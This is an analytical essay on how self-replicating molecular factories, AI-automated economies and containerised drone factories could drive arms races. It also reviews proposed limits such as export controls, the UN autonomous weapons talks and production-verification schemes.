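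Gubrud wrote that a mature molecular factory might copy its basic machines in about 15 minutes. Within hours there would be enough machines to use up the available materials, and a complete build-up of finished weapons might take as little as a day. He expected early versions to be slower and to need special facilities.

If forces double with each generation of machines, a country that starts late would see its rival's relative strength double with every generation it missed. Gubrud thought an advantage of a few to one might guarantee a successful surprise attack. Governments would therefore feel pressure to start first, and a weaker one might start in secret and attack before its rivals caught up.

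He doubted that restraint would last. Once a country could multiply its arsenal at almost no cost, its neighbours would have to worry about the weapons it could make as well as those it had. Even a cautious build-up would prompt similar build-ups elsewhere.

The danger would continue after both sides had armed. Their machines would mingle in places nobody owns, such as the oceans and near-Earth orbit. As the machines multiplied, opposing ones would be closer together, and attacks would reach their targets sooner. An attacker could send an encrypted order in advance so that its machines struck everywhere at once, but the victim could coordinate its response only as fast as signals travel.

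Geometry gives a rough idea of the effect. If *n* machines occupy each unit of volume, the typical distance between neighbours is about

d ≈ n^(−1/3)

With one machine per cubic kilometre of sea, neighbouring machines are about a kilometre apart, and a torpedo moving at an assumed 25 metres per second takes 40 seconds to travel between them. With 1,000 machines per cubic kilometre, the distance falls to about 100 metres and the travel time to four seconds. No human commander could make a considered decision in four seconds, so each side would be tempted to automate its response or strike first.

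### Jeremiah and Altmann

Admiral David Jeremiah, a retired vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, had given a similar warning in 1995. *Nano-tech* quotes him as saying that military uses of molecular manufacturing had "even greater potential than nuclear weapons" to change the balance of power. He also feared that restrictions would give a permanent advantage to anyone who ignored them. A government that believed both claims would have a strong reason to race to develop the technology, even if they were false. Kosal, in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology*, attributes the comparison with nuclear weapons to the technology's proponents. Nobody had built a molecular factory that could support the comparison.

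In *Military Nanotechnology* (2006), Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at the University of Dortmund, accepted much of Gubrud's reasoning. He thought a build-up within days was conceivable eventually but implausible while the technology was new, because engineers would still be learning how to use it. Even early on, a country that concentrated on military uses might be able to multiply some kinds of weapon quickly.

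The kinds of weapons that could be produced quickly would depend partly on materials. Weapons made of steel, aluminium, titanium or copper would still need deliveries of metal. Machines made mostly of light elements such as carbon, oxygen and silicon could take these elements from the air, soil or plants, which would favour small weapons. But destroying a ship or bunker would require tens or hundreds of kilograms of explosive. A force with 1,000 times as many tiny robots as its enemy might therefore have no such advantage against large targets, unless the robots could disable them from inside.

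Altmann also worried that a government might mobilise on a large scale if it believed it had found a self-copying weapon, since a single one could have enormous consequences. If the government was mistaken, the other side would see an unprovoked mobilisation and respond in turn. He expected mistrust even between allies, because neither could be sure what the other would do with a lead.

### The value of a head start

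Suppose two sides have identical factories with a doubling time of *T*, and one side starts earlier by a time *h*. Once both are building, the ratio of their new forces is

2^(h/T)

A three-month lead gives the leading side an advantage of about 1.2 to 1 if the doubling time is a year, and about 8,000 to 1 if it is a week, because three months is long enough for 13 weekly doublings.

These ratios leave out the weapons each side already has. Suppose the new force starts at one ten-thousandth of the size of the existing arsenal. It would be about four fifths as large as that arsenal after 13 doublings and about 1.6 times as large after 14. The new force would overtake the arsenal in a little over three months if it doubled every week, but in a little over 13 years if it doubled every year.

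The arithmetic is much less alarming if the factories depend on a fixed supply of imported parts, because growth then becomes linear. If both sides build at the same constant rate, the ratio is

(t + h)/t

where *t* is the time since the second side began. A three-month lead gives a ratio of 4 to 1 after one month, 2 to 1 after three months and 1.25 to 1 after a year. The leader stays ahead by three months' output, but this matters less as both forces grow. If each side began with an arsenal equal to two years' production, the ratio would never exceed 1.125 to 1.

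### Time to notice and respond

A government that arms first gains a head start equal to the time its rival takes to detect the build-up, decide how to respond and get its own factories running. If this takes three months, the first government has a three-month lead, even when both are equally willing to build.

Fast production also makes it riskier to take time to check the evidence. Suppose a monitoring system looks for a build-up every week and gives a false alarm 1% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 41%. If the government waits for a second alarm the following week before acting, and the errors are independent, the chance of being misled during the year falls to about 0.5%.

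Waiting an extra week increases the rival's relative strength by only about 1% if the doubling time is a year, but doubles it if the doubling time is a week. With such fast doubling, governments would have a strong incentive to act on their first and least reliable evidence, which is when Altmann's cycle of mistaken reactions would be most likely.

Some build-ups may also go undetected until they reach a certain size. If satellites can detect a rival's factories only once there are about 1,000 of them, the rival has already completed ten doublings. A country that responded by building a single factory would be behind by 1,000 to 1, whatever the doubling time. It could narrow the gap by using ordinary industry to build more factories at the start. Building a hundred would cut the ratio to about 10 to 1, if the country could build them before the rival's next few doublings. That is far more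 realistic if the rival's factories double in number every year rather than every week.

### An economy that doubles every year

Gubrud thought advanced artificial intelligence could create a similar arms race without molecular machines. He wrote that a fully automated production system is by definition potentially self-replicating, although it would copy itself more slowly. This is wrong for a single plant, which may be unable to make its own machine tools, but more reasonable for an entire economy, whose factories can make machines for one another.

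*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast an economy could grow if robots replaced its workers and its industries reinvested their output. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI can do the cognitive work humans do, including controlling robots, at a competitive cost. He bases the estimate on US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. With the production methods of 2017, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

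The first doubling would take longer because, as Binder explains in *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, today's economy produces too many consumer goods and too little of the machinery and metal needed to build more factories. Electricity generation, for example, would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

Other estimates are shorter. In *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, Binder allows for cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and other changes in production methods, and his central estimate falls to between four and eight months. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week. They expect industry to move from human workers directed by AI to self-copying machines, and then to atomically precise manufacturing.

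The table applies the head-start formula to these figures. Its last column uses three to one as an example of Gubrud's "few-to-one" advantage.

| Type of production | Doubling time | Force ratio after a three-month lead | Lead that gives three to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated economy without fossil fuels | About 2 years | 1.1 to 1 | 3 years 2 months |
| Automated economy using 2017 methods | 1 year | 1.2 to 1 | 19 months |
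| Automated economy using improved methods | 4–8 months | 1.3–1.7 to 1 | 6–13 months |
| Fastest industrial growth discussed | 1 week | About 8,000 to 1 | 11 days |
| Mature molecular manufacturing | 15 minutes | Materials would run out first | 24 minutes |

At Binder's growth rates, the main danger would come from a rival that saw a country's growth and could not match it, perhaps because it lacked the AI or had restricted the robots. Binder calculates that a two-year head start would give a country four times the production. Surprise would matter less, because an economy can't double its power stations, mines and factories in secret, and a rival that responded within three months would lose little. Binder also argues, in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, that competition makes restraint unstable, as Gubrud concluded.

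Davidson and MacAskill suggest that an economy twice the size of its rival's could gain the equivalent of a 30-year technological advantage, enough for military dominance. If so, force ratios greatly understate the value of a lead. But a technical advantage can disappear quickly in war, as Ukraine found with its Turkish-built drones.

A growing economy also has to choose between making weapons and making more factories. Suppose two countries with automated economies each start with an output of one unit a year. The first reinvests everything for two years, which quadruples its output, and then makes only weapons. The second spends half its output on weapons from the beginning, so its output doubles every 20 months on Binder's figures. The second country would have more new weapons for about two years and seven months, after which the first would rapidly pull ahead. The second would therefore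 have a reason to attack before then, even if its rival had not yet built any new weapons.

All this depends on AI that does not exist yet, and Binder thinks current systems are not close to it. He acknowledges in *AI industrial takeoff part 1* that most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) assesses nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks. It concludes that such growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted.

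### Resource limits and nuclear weapons

Every build-up must eventually run short of materials or energy. If two rivals have equal resources, the one that starts later eventually reaches the same limit, and the leader's advantage disappears. Suppose each side reaches the limit after 20 weekly doublings and one starts 13 weeks before the other. The leader would stop growing in week 20, when it would be ahead by about 8,000 to 1, and its rival would draw level in week 33. A leader that wanted to use its advantage would have to do so before then.

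Nuclear weapons are a stronger objection to Gubrud's argument. A country with four times as many drones as its enemy would still have good reason not to attack if the enemy could destroy its cities. Gubrud expected nuclear weapons to deter attacks until molecular technology became very refined. He thought a country that was falling behind might enlarge its nuclear arsenal, and that the larger nuclear powers could build tens of thousands of warheads with conventional technology in about a decade.

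Nuclear deterrence requires nuclear weapons to survive an attack and reach their targets. Gubrud argued that seas full of tiny sensors would expose missile submarines, while machines could dig deep shelters and produce interceptors in enormous numbers. If a country faces 400 warheads and each interceptor has a 70% chance of stopping one, three interceptors per warhead would let about 11 warheads through on average. Seven per warhead, or 2,800 in total, would reduce the average to below 0.1.

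This assumes that the interceptors fail independently and can distinguish warheads from decoys. With nine convincing decoys per warhead, the defender would need ten times as many interceptors. Still, a nuclear power that saw its rival producing interceptors on this scale might fear that its arsenal would soon be useless. Altmann warned that such fears would strengthen the case for using nuclear weapons early.

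The fastest scenarios may also be impossible. Vandermolen cites Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who argued that molecular assemblers could not work, but finds his arguments inconclusive. Gubrud conceded in 1997 that nobody was close to building one. His warnings about a 15-minute doubling time are therefore a reason to monitor the technology, but they do not describe an arms race that governments face now.

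### Could matched build-ups be stable?

Vandermolen expected molecular manufacturing to allow military build-ups in weeks or months, so that arms races could break out repeatedly around the world. He conceded in an endnote that such races could stabilise some rivalries if both sides made only conventional weapons and had matching stockpiles, but he called it naive to depend on this.

Fast replacement could also help stabilise a rivalry. If a surprise attack destroys half of a country's weapons but leaves its factories intact, the country can rebuild, and the loss becomes small compared with later production. If the attack destroys half of its self-copying factories, the country stays one doubling behind until its rival's growth reaches a limit. Fast production therefore makes it less useful to attack weapons and more useful to attack factories. Whether fast production makes a crisis more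 dangerous depends largely on whether the factories can survive an attack.

Hiding the factories would help them survive an attack, but would also make a build-up harder to detect. A government that knew its rival's factories were hidden would have less hope of destroying them in a first strike and more reason to assume there were many.

*War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, argues that a stable balance like that of the Cold War is unlikely, and that countries able to make everything they need would trade less and have less incentive to stay on good terms. Gubrud made the same point about trade. Today's drone factories have not had this effect, because they still need imported motors and chips. But dependence on a third country does little to restrain two enemies that both buy from it.

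### The drone race between Russia and Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides evidence of how a production race develops once fighting begins. It cannot show whether fast production starts wars, because Russia invaded before either side was making small attack drones in large numbers.

Ukraine's output has grown enormously, but its factories do not copy themselves. Money, workers and imported components limit how fast output grows, and the linear formula describes this kind of growth better than the exponential one.

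Heavy losses also reduce an early lead in weapons. At Ukraine's stated loss rate of 10,000 drones a month, a surplus of 30,000 would last three months. After that, the balance would depend on how many drones each side was making. A surplus could still matter in the opening weeks of a war, so an attacker might build one in secret, but the attacker would have to win quickly to benefit.

Changes in design, such as Russia's switch to fibre-controlled drones, can matter as much as quantity. If a new jammer stops three quarters of an enemy's drones, it cancels a four-to-one advantage in numbers, or two doublings. In such a race, a government has less reason to fear a rival's early lead, because many of the rival's stockpiled drones may be obsolete before it uses them, and more reason to fear a rival that can change its designs quickly.

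### Factories as early targets

Altmann predicted that if armed forces adopted molecular technology, the new systems would immediately become main targets. Ordinary drone factories could become main targets too, and Ukraine already hides many of its own for this reason.

An enemy that planned to attack a weapons factory would want to do so as soon as possible, because an earlier strike prevents more production. A container factory that makes 50 drones a month could produce 600 in a year. Destroying it on the first day of a war would prevent all 600, while destroying it 11 months later would prevent only the last 50.

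This reasoning assumes that the factory limits production. If motors or chips are the bottleneck, the defenders can send them to another factory, and an attack would achieve little beyond destroying machines and depriving the defenders of trained staff. An enemy might do better to attack the warehouse or port through which the parts arrive. Spare factories would further reduce the incentive to attack any one of them, so a force with ten small factories and a single store of motors should worry most about an attack on the store.

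A factory's location affects how far a war spreads. A workshop beside a frontline unit adds a target to an area already under attack, but a plant in an allied country could draw that country into the fighting. If the US Army supplied troops across the Pacific from South Korea, for example, an enemy would have to choose between sparing an important source of weapons and attacking a country that might otherwise stay out. That choice could deter the enemy, but it could also widen the war in its first days.

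### Drones that are easy to replace

Leaders may be more willing to use force if they risk only machines they can replace. A commander with 100 drones and no resupply for a year has to use them sparingly, but one who receives 50 new drones a month can lose 50 every month without weakening the force.

Gubrud went further and worried about an automated military that leaders could order into action "without delay or resistance". Soldiers and workers get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to take part in a senseless war, which can slow a government down. Binder similarly argues that governments have had to answer to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. This restraint still exists with today's drone factories, because people assemble and fly the drones, and a war fought with them can still kill many soldiers and civilians.

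Unmanned aircraft can also make it easier for a country not to retaliate. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because he thought the expected deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might have decided differently if Iran had killed a pilot.

Cheap drones could produce more small clashes while making each one less likely to escalate. The overall risk of war depends on the size of both effects. If replaceable drones made clashes five times as common but halved the chance that each led to war, the overall risk would be about two and a half times as high, as long as that chance remained small. Nobody has measured either effect for drones made in the field.

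Both sides also need to interpret a clash in the same way. A government may regard its armed drone as disposable, but the people it attacks will care about the damage it does. If the drone kills someone, its owner's ability to print another drone body overnight gives the other side no reason to hold back.

### Weapons factories among merchant cargo

A factory in a standard shipping container looks much like ordinary cargo. That makes it easy to transport and hard to find, but it could make an enemy suspicious of civilian ships. Under the law of naval warfare, an enemy merchant ship can become a lawful target if it carries military materials, and an attacker would have an even stronger legal case if the ship carried a working weapons factory.

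Suppose one merchant ship in 1,000 carries a military container, and a surveillance system identifies every such ship but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of 1,000 ships, it would flag about 11, and ten of those would be false alarms. A navy that attacked every flagged ship would mostly hit civilian ships. Searching the flagged ships would be much safer for their crews, but a navy may be unable to do that where its own ships are under threat.

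A commander has more time to search a container if it holds a factory than if it holds finished missiles. A factory needs hours or days to produce a drone, so the commander can usually wait for better information, but finished missiles could be fired without warning. The containerised missiles that the Pentagon is buying are therefore a greater danger to merchant shipping than the factories. A commander who can't tell the two kinds of container apart may treat both as if they held missiles.

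So far, armed forces have tested factories at sea mostly aboard naval ships, including USS Essex and an American aircraft carrier. An enemy would already regard those ships as military targets, so the factories gave it no new reason to suspect merchant ships. The risk would rise if a navy moved them onto commercial ships to save space or conceal them. Even a few well-publicised cases could affect thousands of ships, because an enemy could no longer assume that a container on a merchant ship held only cargo.

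## What limits have been proposed, and could they be checked?

No treaty deals specifically with field factories or self-replicating ones. Existing rules mostly control trade in machines and technical data. Writers on molecular manufacturing have proposed limiting research or production itself.

| What is limited | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Ban on developing molecular manufacturing | Laboratories are easy to hide and the civilian benefits are large |
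| Machines | Export licences for metal printers | The same machines make civilian goods |
| Design files | Licences for weapon drawings | Anyone with a copy can make more copies |
| Imported components | Quotas on motors or chips | Civilian buyers use them too |
| Finished weapons | Ban on certain autonomous weapons | A factory can make more after inspectors leave |
| Production rate | Cap on monthly drone output | A factory can change its output overnight |

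### Regulate, wait or ban

Vandermolen considered three policies for molecular manufacturing: international regulation, leaving development to the market, and a ban on research.

Vandermolen preferred regulation by an international organisation. It would run a crash programme to develop the sealed nanofactory before anyone else, then distribute copies around the world, starting with the poorest regions. Governments that already had cheap goods would have less reason to develop an uncontrolled version, and the organisation could use access to the nanofactories as leverage over any that tried. He opposed a purely American programme because it might fall behind rivals that drew on scientists everywhere, and because other countries would resent the United States as the only power with the technology.

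He called leaving the technology to the market "a strategy of hope". Several countries would probably develop it at different times, and the leader would be the least willing to accept limits. A research ban would fail because inspectors would have no exotic material, such as uranium, to detect from a distance. Poor countries would also want the technology for clean water and housing. If one country cheated, the others would have no defence unless they had secretly broken the ban themselves.

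Vandermolen's objection to a ban also applies to his own plan, because the international organisation would have to find the same hidden laboratories. He admits that some groups would hide their projects, but expects free nanofactories to make fewer groups want to. This might work for a government that wants clean water, but not for an army that wants weapons the nanofactory is restricted from making. The plan also requires the approved machine to be the only one of its kind. Ordinary 3D printers can no longer meet that condition because they are already on sale around the world.

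### Gubrud's case for verified limits

In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud wanted to limit how many weapons countries could build. He acknowledged that a ban on making weapons with molecular machines is easy to dismiss as impossible to verify, but he thought inspectors could check a promise not to build huge arsenals or the facilities to produce them. Each country would let its treaty partners place monitoring equipment on its territory.

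He expected a weak version of this arrangement to collapse in a serious crisis, when threatened governments would withdraw. A stronger version would therefore have to be in place before a confrontation, when the public worries least about war and supports arms control least. The first steps he proposed included a ban on weapons in orbit, agreement on who owns resources in space and the oceans, and complete nuclear disarmament. Ultimately, he wanted countries to join a single security system and give up some sovereignty, while keeping their own local laws.

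Countries that trusted each other enough to join such a system would have much less need for arms control. Nuclear disarmament would also remove a deterrent that Gubrud expected to restrain the first countries with molecular weapons. He recognised this conflict but considered the existing danger of nuclear war more urgent.

### Altmann's criteria

Altmann proposed limits for countries that still distrust each other and keep their own armies. He describes preventive arms control as banning a dangerous military technology before anyone deploys it. Researchers first analyse the technology and its military uses, then judge both against a set of criteria, and finally devise limits and ways to verify them.

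The criteria fall into three groups. The first covers whether the technology would undermine arms-control treaties, break humanitarian law or help to make weapons of mass destruction. The second covers military stability, arms races and the spread of weapons or knowledge. The third covers harm to people, the environment, political systems and infrastructure. A crewed container that prints lawful drones would raise concerns mainly about the spread of weapons. A self-copying weapons factory would also fail the stability criteria, for the reasons Gubrud gave.

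Altmann also preferred bans that start at development. If a ban covers only deployment, each side can develop and test the weapon and then deploy it at short notice, so neither side feels safe. One exception is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which bans their use and transfer but not their development. In practice it stopped development too, partly because armies had little interest in such weapons, far less than they have in drones.

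His approach works only if development and testing take long enough for inspectors to notice. That was a reasonable assumption for the weapons of 2006, but the Air Force's Black Phoenix team went from a requirement to a flying drone within 24 hours. Inspectors would be unlikely to catch a project that short, so a treaty on printed drones would have to rely more on limiting production.

### Export licences and files

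The United States requires licences to export many machines with military uses. It coordinates its control list with other countries through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of 42 states. New controls are hard to agree on because the group decides by consensus and includes Russia.

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department, acting with a smaller group of allies, added some metal 3D printers to its own export control list. The entry covers machines that fuse metal with a laser, electron beam or electric arc in a vacuum or inert gas, if they monitor the build and correct it automatically. The department issued this as an interim final rule, so it took effect but could still be revised.

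As written in 2024, the entry for metal printers would not cover the xCell's printers, which print nylon, or cold-spray machines like SPEE3D's, which use none of the three heat sources. Both could still need a licence under other rules, but the entry does little to restrict the kind of factory that made drones aboard USS Essex.

American controls on technical data matter more for such a factory. Sending weapon drawings abroad generally requires a licence, even if no machine crosses a border. Showing them to a foreign citizen inside the United States can also require one.

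These controls are much harder to enforce for files than for machines. Customs officers can hold a printer at a port, and its buyer will later need spare parts and repairs. A 50-megabyte design file takes four seconds to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, and the sender keeps the original. In 2013 a Texas group, Defense Distributed, published files for a printable plastic pistol. The State Department had them taken down within days, but by then people had downloaded them about 100,000 times.

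Licences still restrain companies, which could lose contracts and property by breaking them. A drone maker also needs more than a file, including motors, electronics and experience with the printer. Controls on files therefore slow an inexperienced group more than a government whose engineers could copy a frame from a captured drone.

### Selling the whole factory

The makers of container factories also offer materials, software or training, which make up much of what a file doesn't include. A buyer no longer has to get them from separate suppliers, each of which might ask questions.

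Selling a factory also makes it harder for the exporting government to know what it has approved. Firestorm's Indo-Pacific customer ordered more than 200 finished drones and five factories. At 50 drones a month each, the factories could make 3,000 in a year. They could also switch to a design that did not exist when officials approved the sale. A licence could limit a factory to certain designs, but the exporting government would need access to the factory to check.

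The seller keeps some influence as long as the buyer needs its nylon powder, spare parts or software updates. This influence would weaken if the buyer found other suppliers, and disappear if the factory could make its own parts and feedstock. Such a factory could also make copies of itself for other countries without the seller's consent.

### The United Nations talks

United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, produced a draft rule on manufacturing that diplomats later dropped. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the talks' group of governmental experts, stated that countries "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. It would have let countries keep a minimum number of these weapons for training and for developing countermeasures.

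On 3 September 2026 the group's chair removed a paragraph that, according to Austria's delegate, had covered manufacturing. He explained, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026), that some governments rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but he feared that "should" would weaken duties countries already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia had wanted the text to address transfers of autonomous weapons and the risk of their ending up in the wrong hands.

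The group adopted its report by consensus the next day, according to the transcript of the United Nations' later *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At that conference, Austria complained about the loss of "important paragraphs", so the group had apparently not restored the manufacturing rule. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activities.

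The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted stronger rules, but even its proposals didn't mention production. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked governments to ban the development and use of autonomous weapons that target people. It also wanted to restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. This would rule out targets like a civilian bus that has carried troops, which may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon strikes it.

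The review conference ended on 21 November with a two-year mandate to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that governments did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, but that the experts may recommend one. Around 100 countries had supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Any of the 128 members of the treaty under review can block a decision.

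If the manufacturing rule returned in the same form, it would barely affect field factories. It covered only weapons that choose and attack targets without a human operator and that nobody could use lawfully, so a container factory could print thousands of piloted drones without breaking it. Another part of the 2025 draft, more relevant to redesigns in the field, advised countries to review any change to an autonomous weapon that significantly altered the weapon's effects or how it selected and attacked targets.

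### Counting factories

Inspectors can check a limit on missiles by counting them, but a limit on what printers make is harder to check. The same container of printers might make valve handwheels one day and drone frames the next, and its operators can delete the design files before inspectors arrive.

Cold War negotiators faced a similar problem with missiles that could carry different numbers of warheads. They assigned each type of missile a fixed number, whatever a particular missile carried. A production treaty could likewise count every container at its maximum output. Ten xCells would count as 500 drones a month, even if they made only spare parts. Inspectors would then only have to count containers. But this would penalise repair workshops, and a government could evade the limit by making frames on ordinary desktop printers.

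The alternative is for inspectors to visit workshops at random. Suppose a country has 1,000 workshops, 20 of which secretly make weapons, and inspectors visit 50. They would have about a 64% chance of visiting at least one of the 20. They would still have to recognise what that workshop had been making, perhaps from leftover frames or explosives.

Altmann thought this kind of inspection could work while production took place in a few central facilities. But he feared that if small, cheap units could do the same work, even surprise inspections anywhere in a country might require too much effort. The treaty against biological weapons, which covers equipment with many medical uses, has a similar long-running problem. Talks on an inspection system began in 1995 and stopped in 2001 after the United States withdrew. CBW Events reports that in 2026 diplomats were still drafting text on what verification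 discussions might cover.

Altmann points out that verification organisations costing tens of millions of euros or dollars a year can help countries avoid spending billions on weapons and troops.

### Counting components

Inspectors could instead track the parts and materials that a drone factory needs. The table uses the earlier example of a one-kilogram quadcopter and adds a one-kilogram explosive charge.

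| Item | Amount for 1,000 drones | Problem for inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Feedstock | 300 kg of nylon | Nylon has many uses, and some printers accept recycled plastic |
| Batteries | 350 kg | One electric car stores about as much energy |
| Motors | 4,000, weighing 200 kg | Civilian drones use the same kinds |
| Electronics, including chips | 1,000 sets, weighing 100 kg | They are easy to smuggle and stockpile |
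| Explosives | 1 tonne | About 100 artillery shells contain as much, at an assumed 10 kg each |

Explosives distinguish an armed drone from a civilian one, but armies already own so much that diverting a tonne would be easy. Motors are probably the best item to count today. They are harder to hide than chips, every quadcopter needs four, and a typical field factory can't make them. Inspectors could compare deliveries with stocks and known uses:

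possible hidden drones = (motors delivered − motors in stock − motors accounted for) ÷ 4

The calculation needs very accurate records. If civilian firms use 100,000 motors a month and can't account for 4% of them, those 4,000 motors would be enough for 1,000 drones. Countries that export motors would also have to share their sales figures. In wartime, an army could claim that the missing motors were in drones it had lost, and inspectors could rarely check this.

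Counting chips inside finished equipment would be even more intrusive. Altmann considered a ban on advanced microprocessors in military systems and concluded that inspectors would have to open every system. No army would accept that, so he preferred limits on features that inspectors can see from outside.

### When higher closure defeats inspection

Counting motors stops working once factories can make them from common materials. Inspectors would then have to track something the factories still import, such as magnets or electronics. A factory that could make 90% of a quadcopter by mass still could not finish one without the electronics. A treaty could therefore limit production even if factories made most of each drone themselves, provided that inspectors could track one essential import.

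The method would probably fail before closure reached 100%, because the last parts still imported are likely to be the lightest. The electronics for 10,000 quadcopters weigh one tonne. A government could stockpile them before a treaty took effect and then make the drones without buying anything inspectors were tracking.

A fully self-replicating factory would leave inspectors no essential import to count. They would have to find the factory itself before it had made too many copies. If each inspection has an independent 50% chance of finding an illegal group of factories, five inspections give about a 97% chance. To fit in five before one factory becomes ten, inspectors must visit at least every

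T × log₂(10) ÷ 5 ≈ 0.66 T

where *T* is the doubling time. This is about eight months if the factories double in number every year, but less than five days if they double every week.

Altmann wanted to restrict general-purpose molecular factories to a few installations, where inspectors could at least watch them. He thought limits on self-replicating molecular systems would be extremely difficult to verify, because a single unit might give its owner a decisive advantage. He would have left most research open, except for work that could create self-replicating systems, because they might be impossible to contain.
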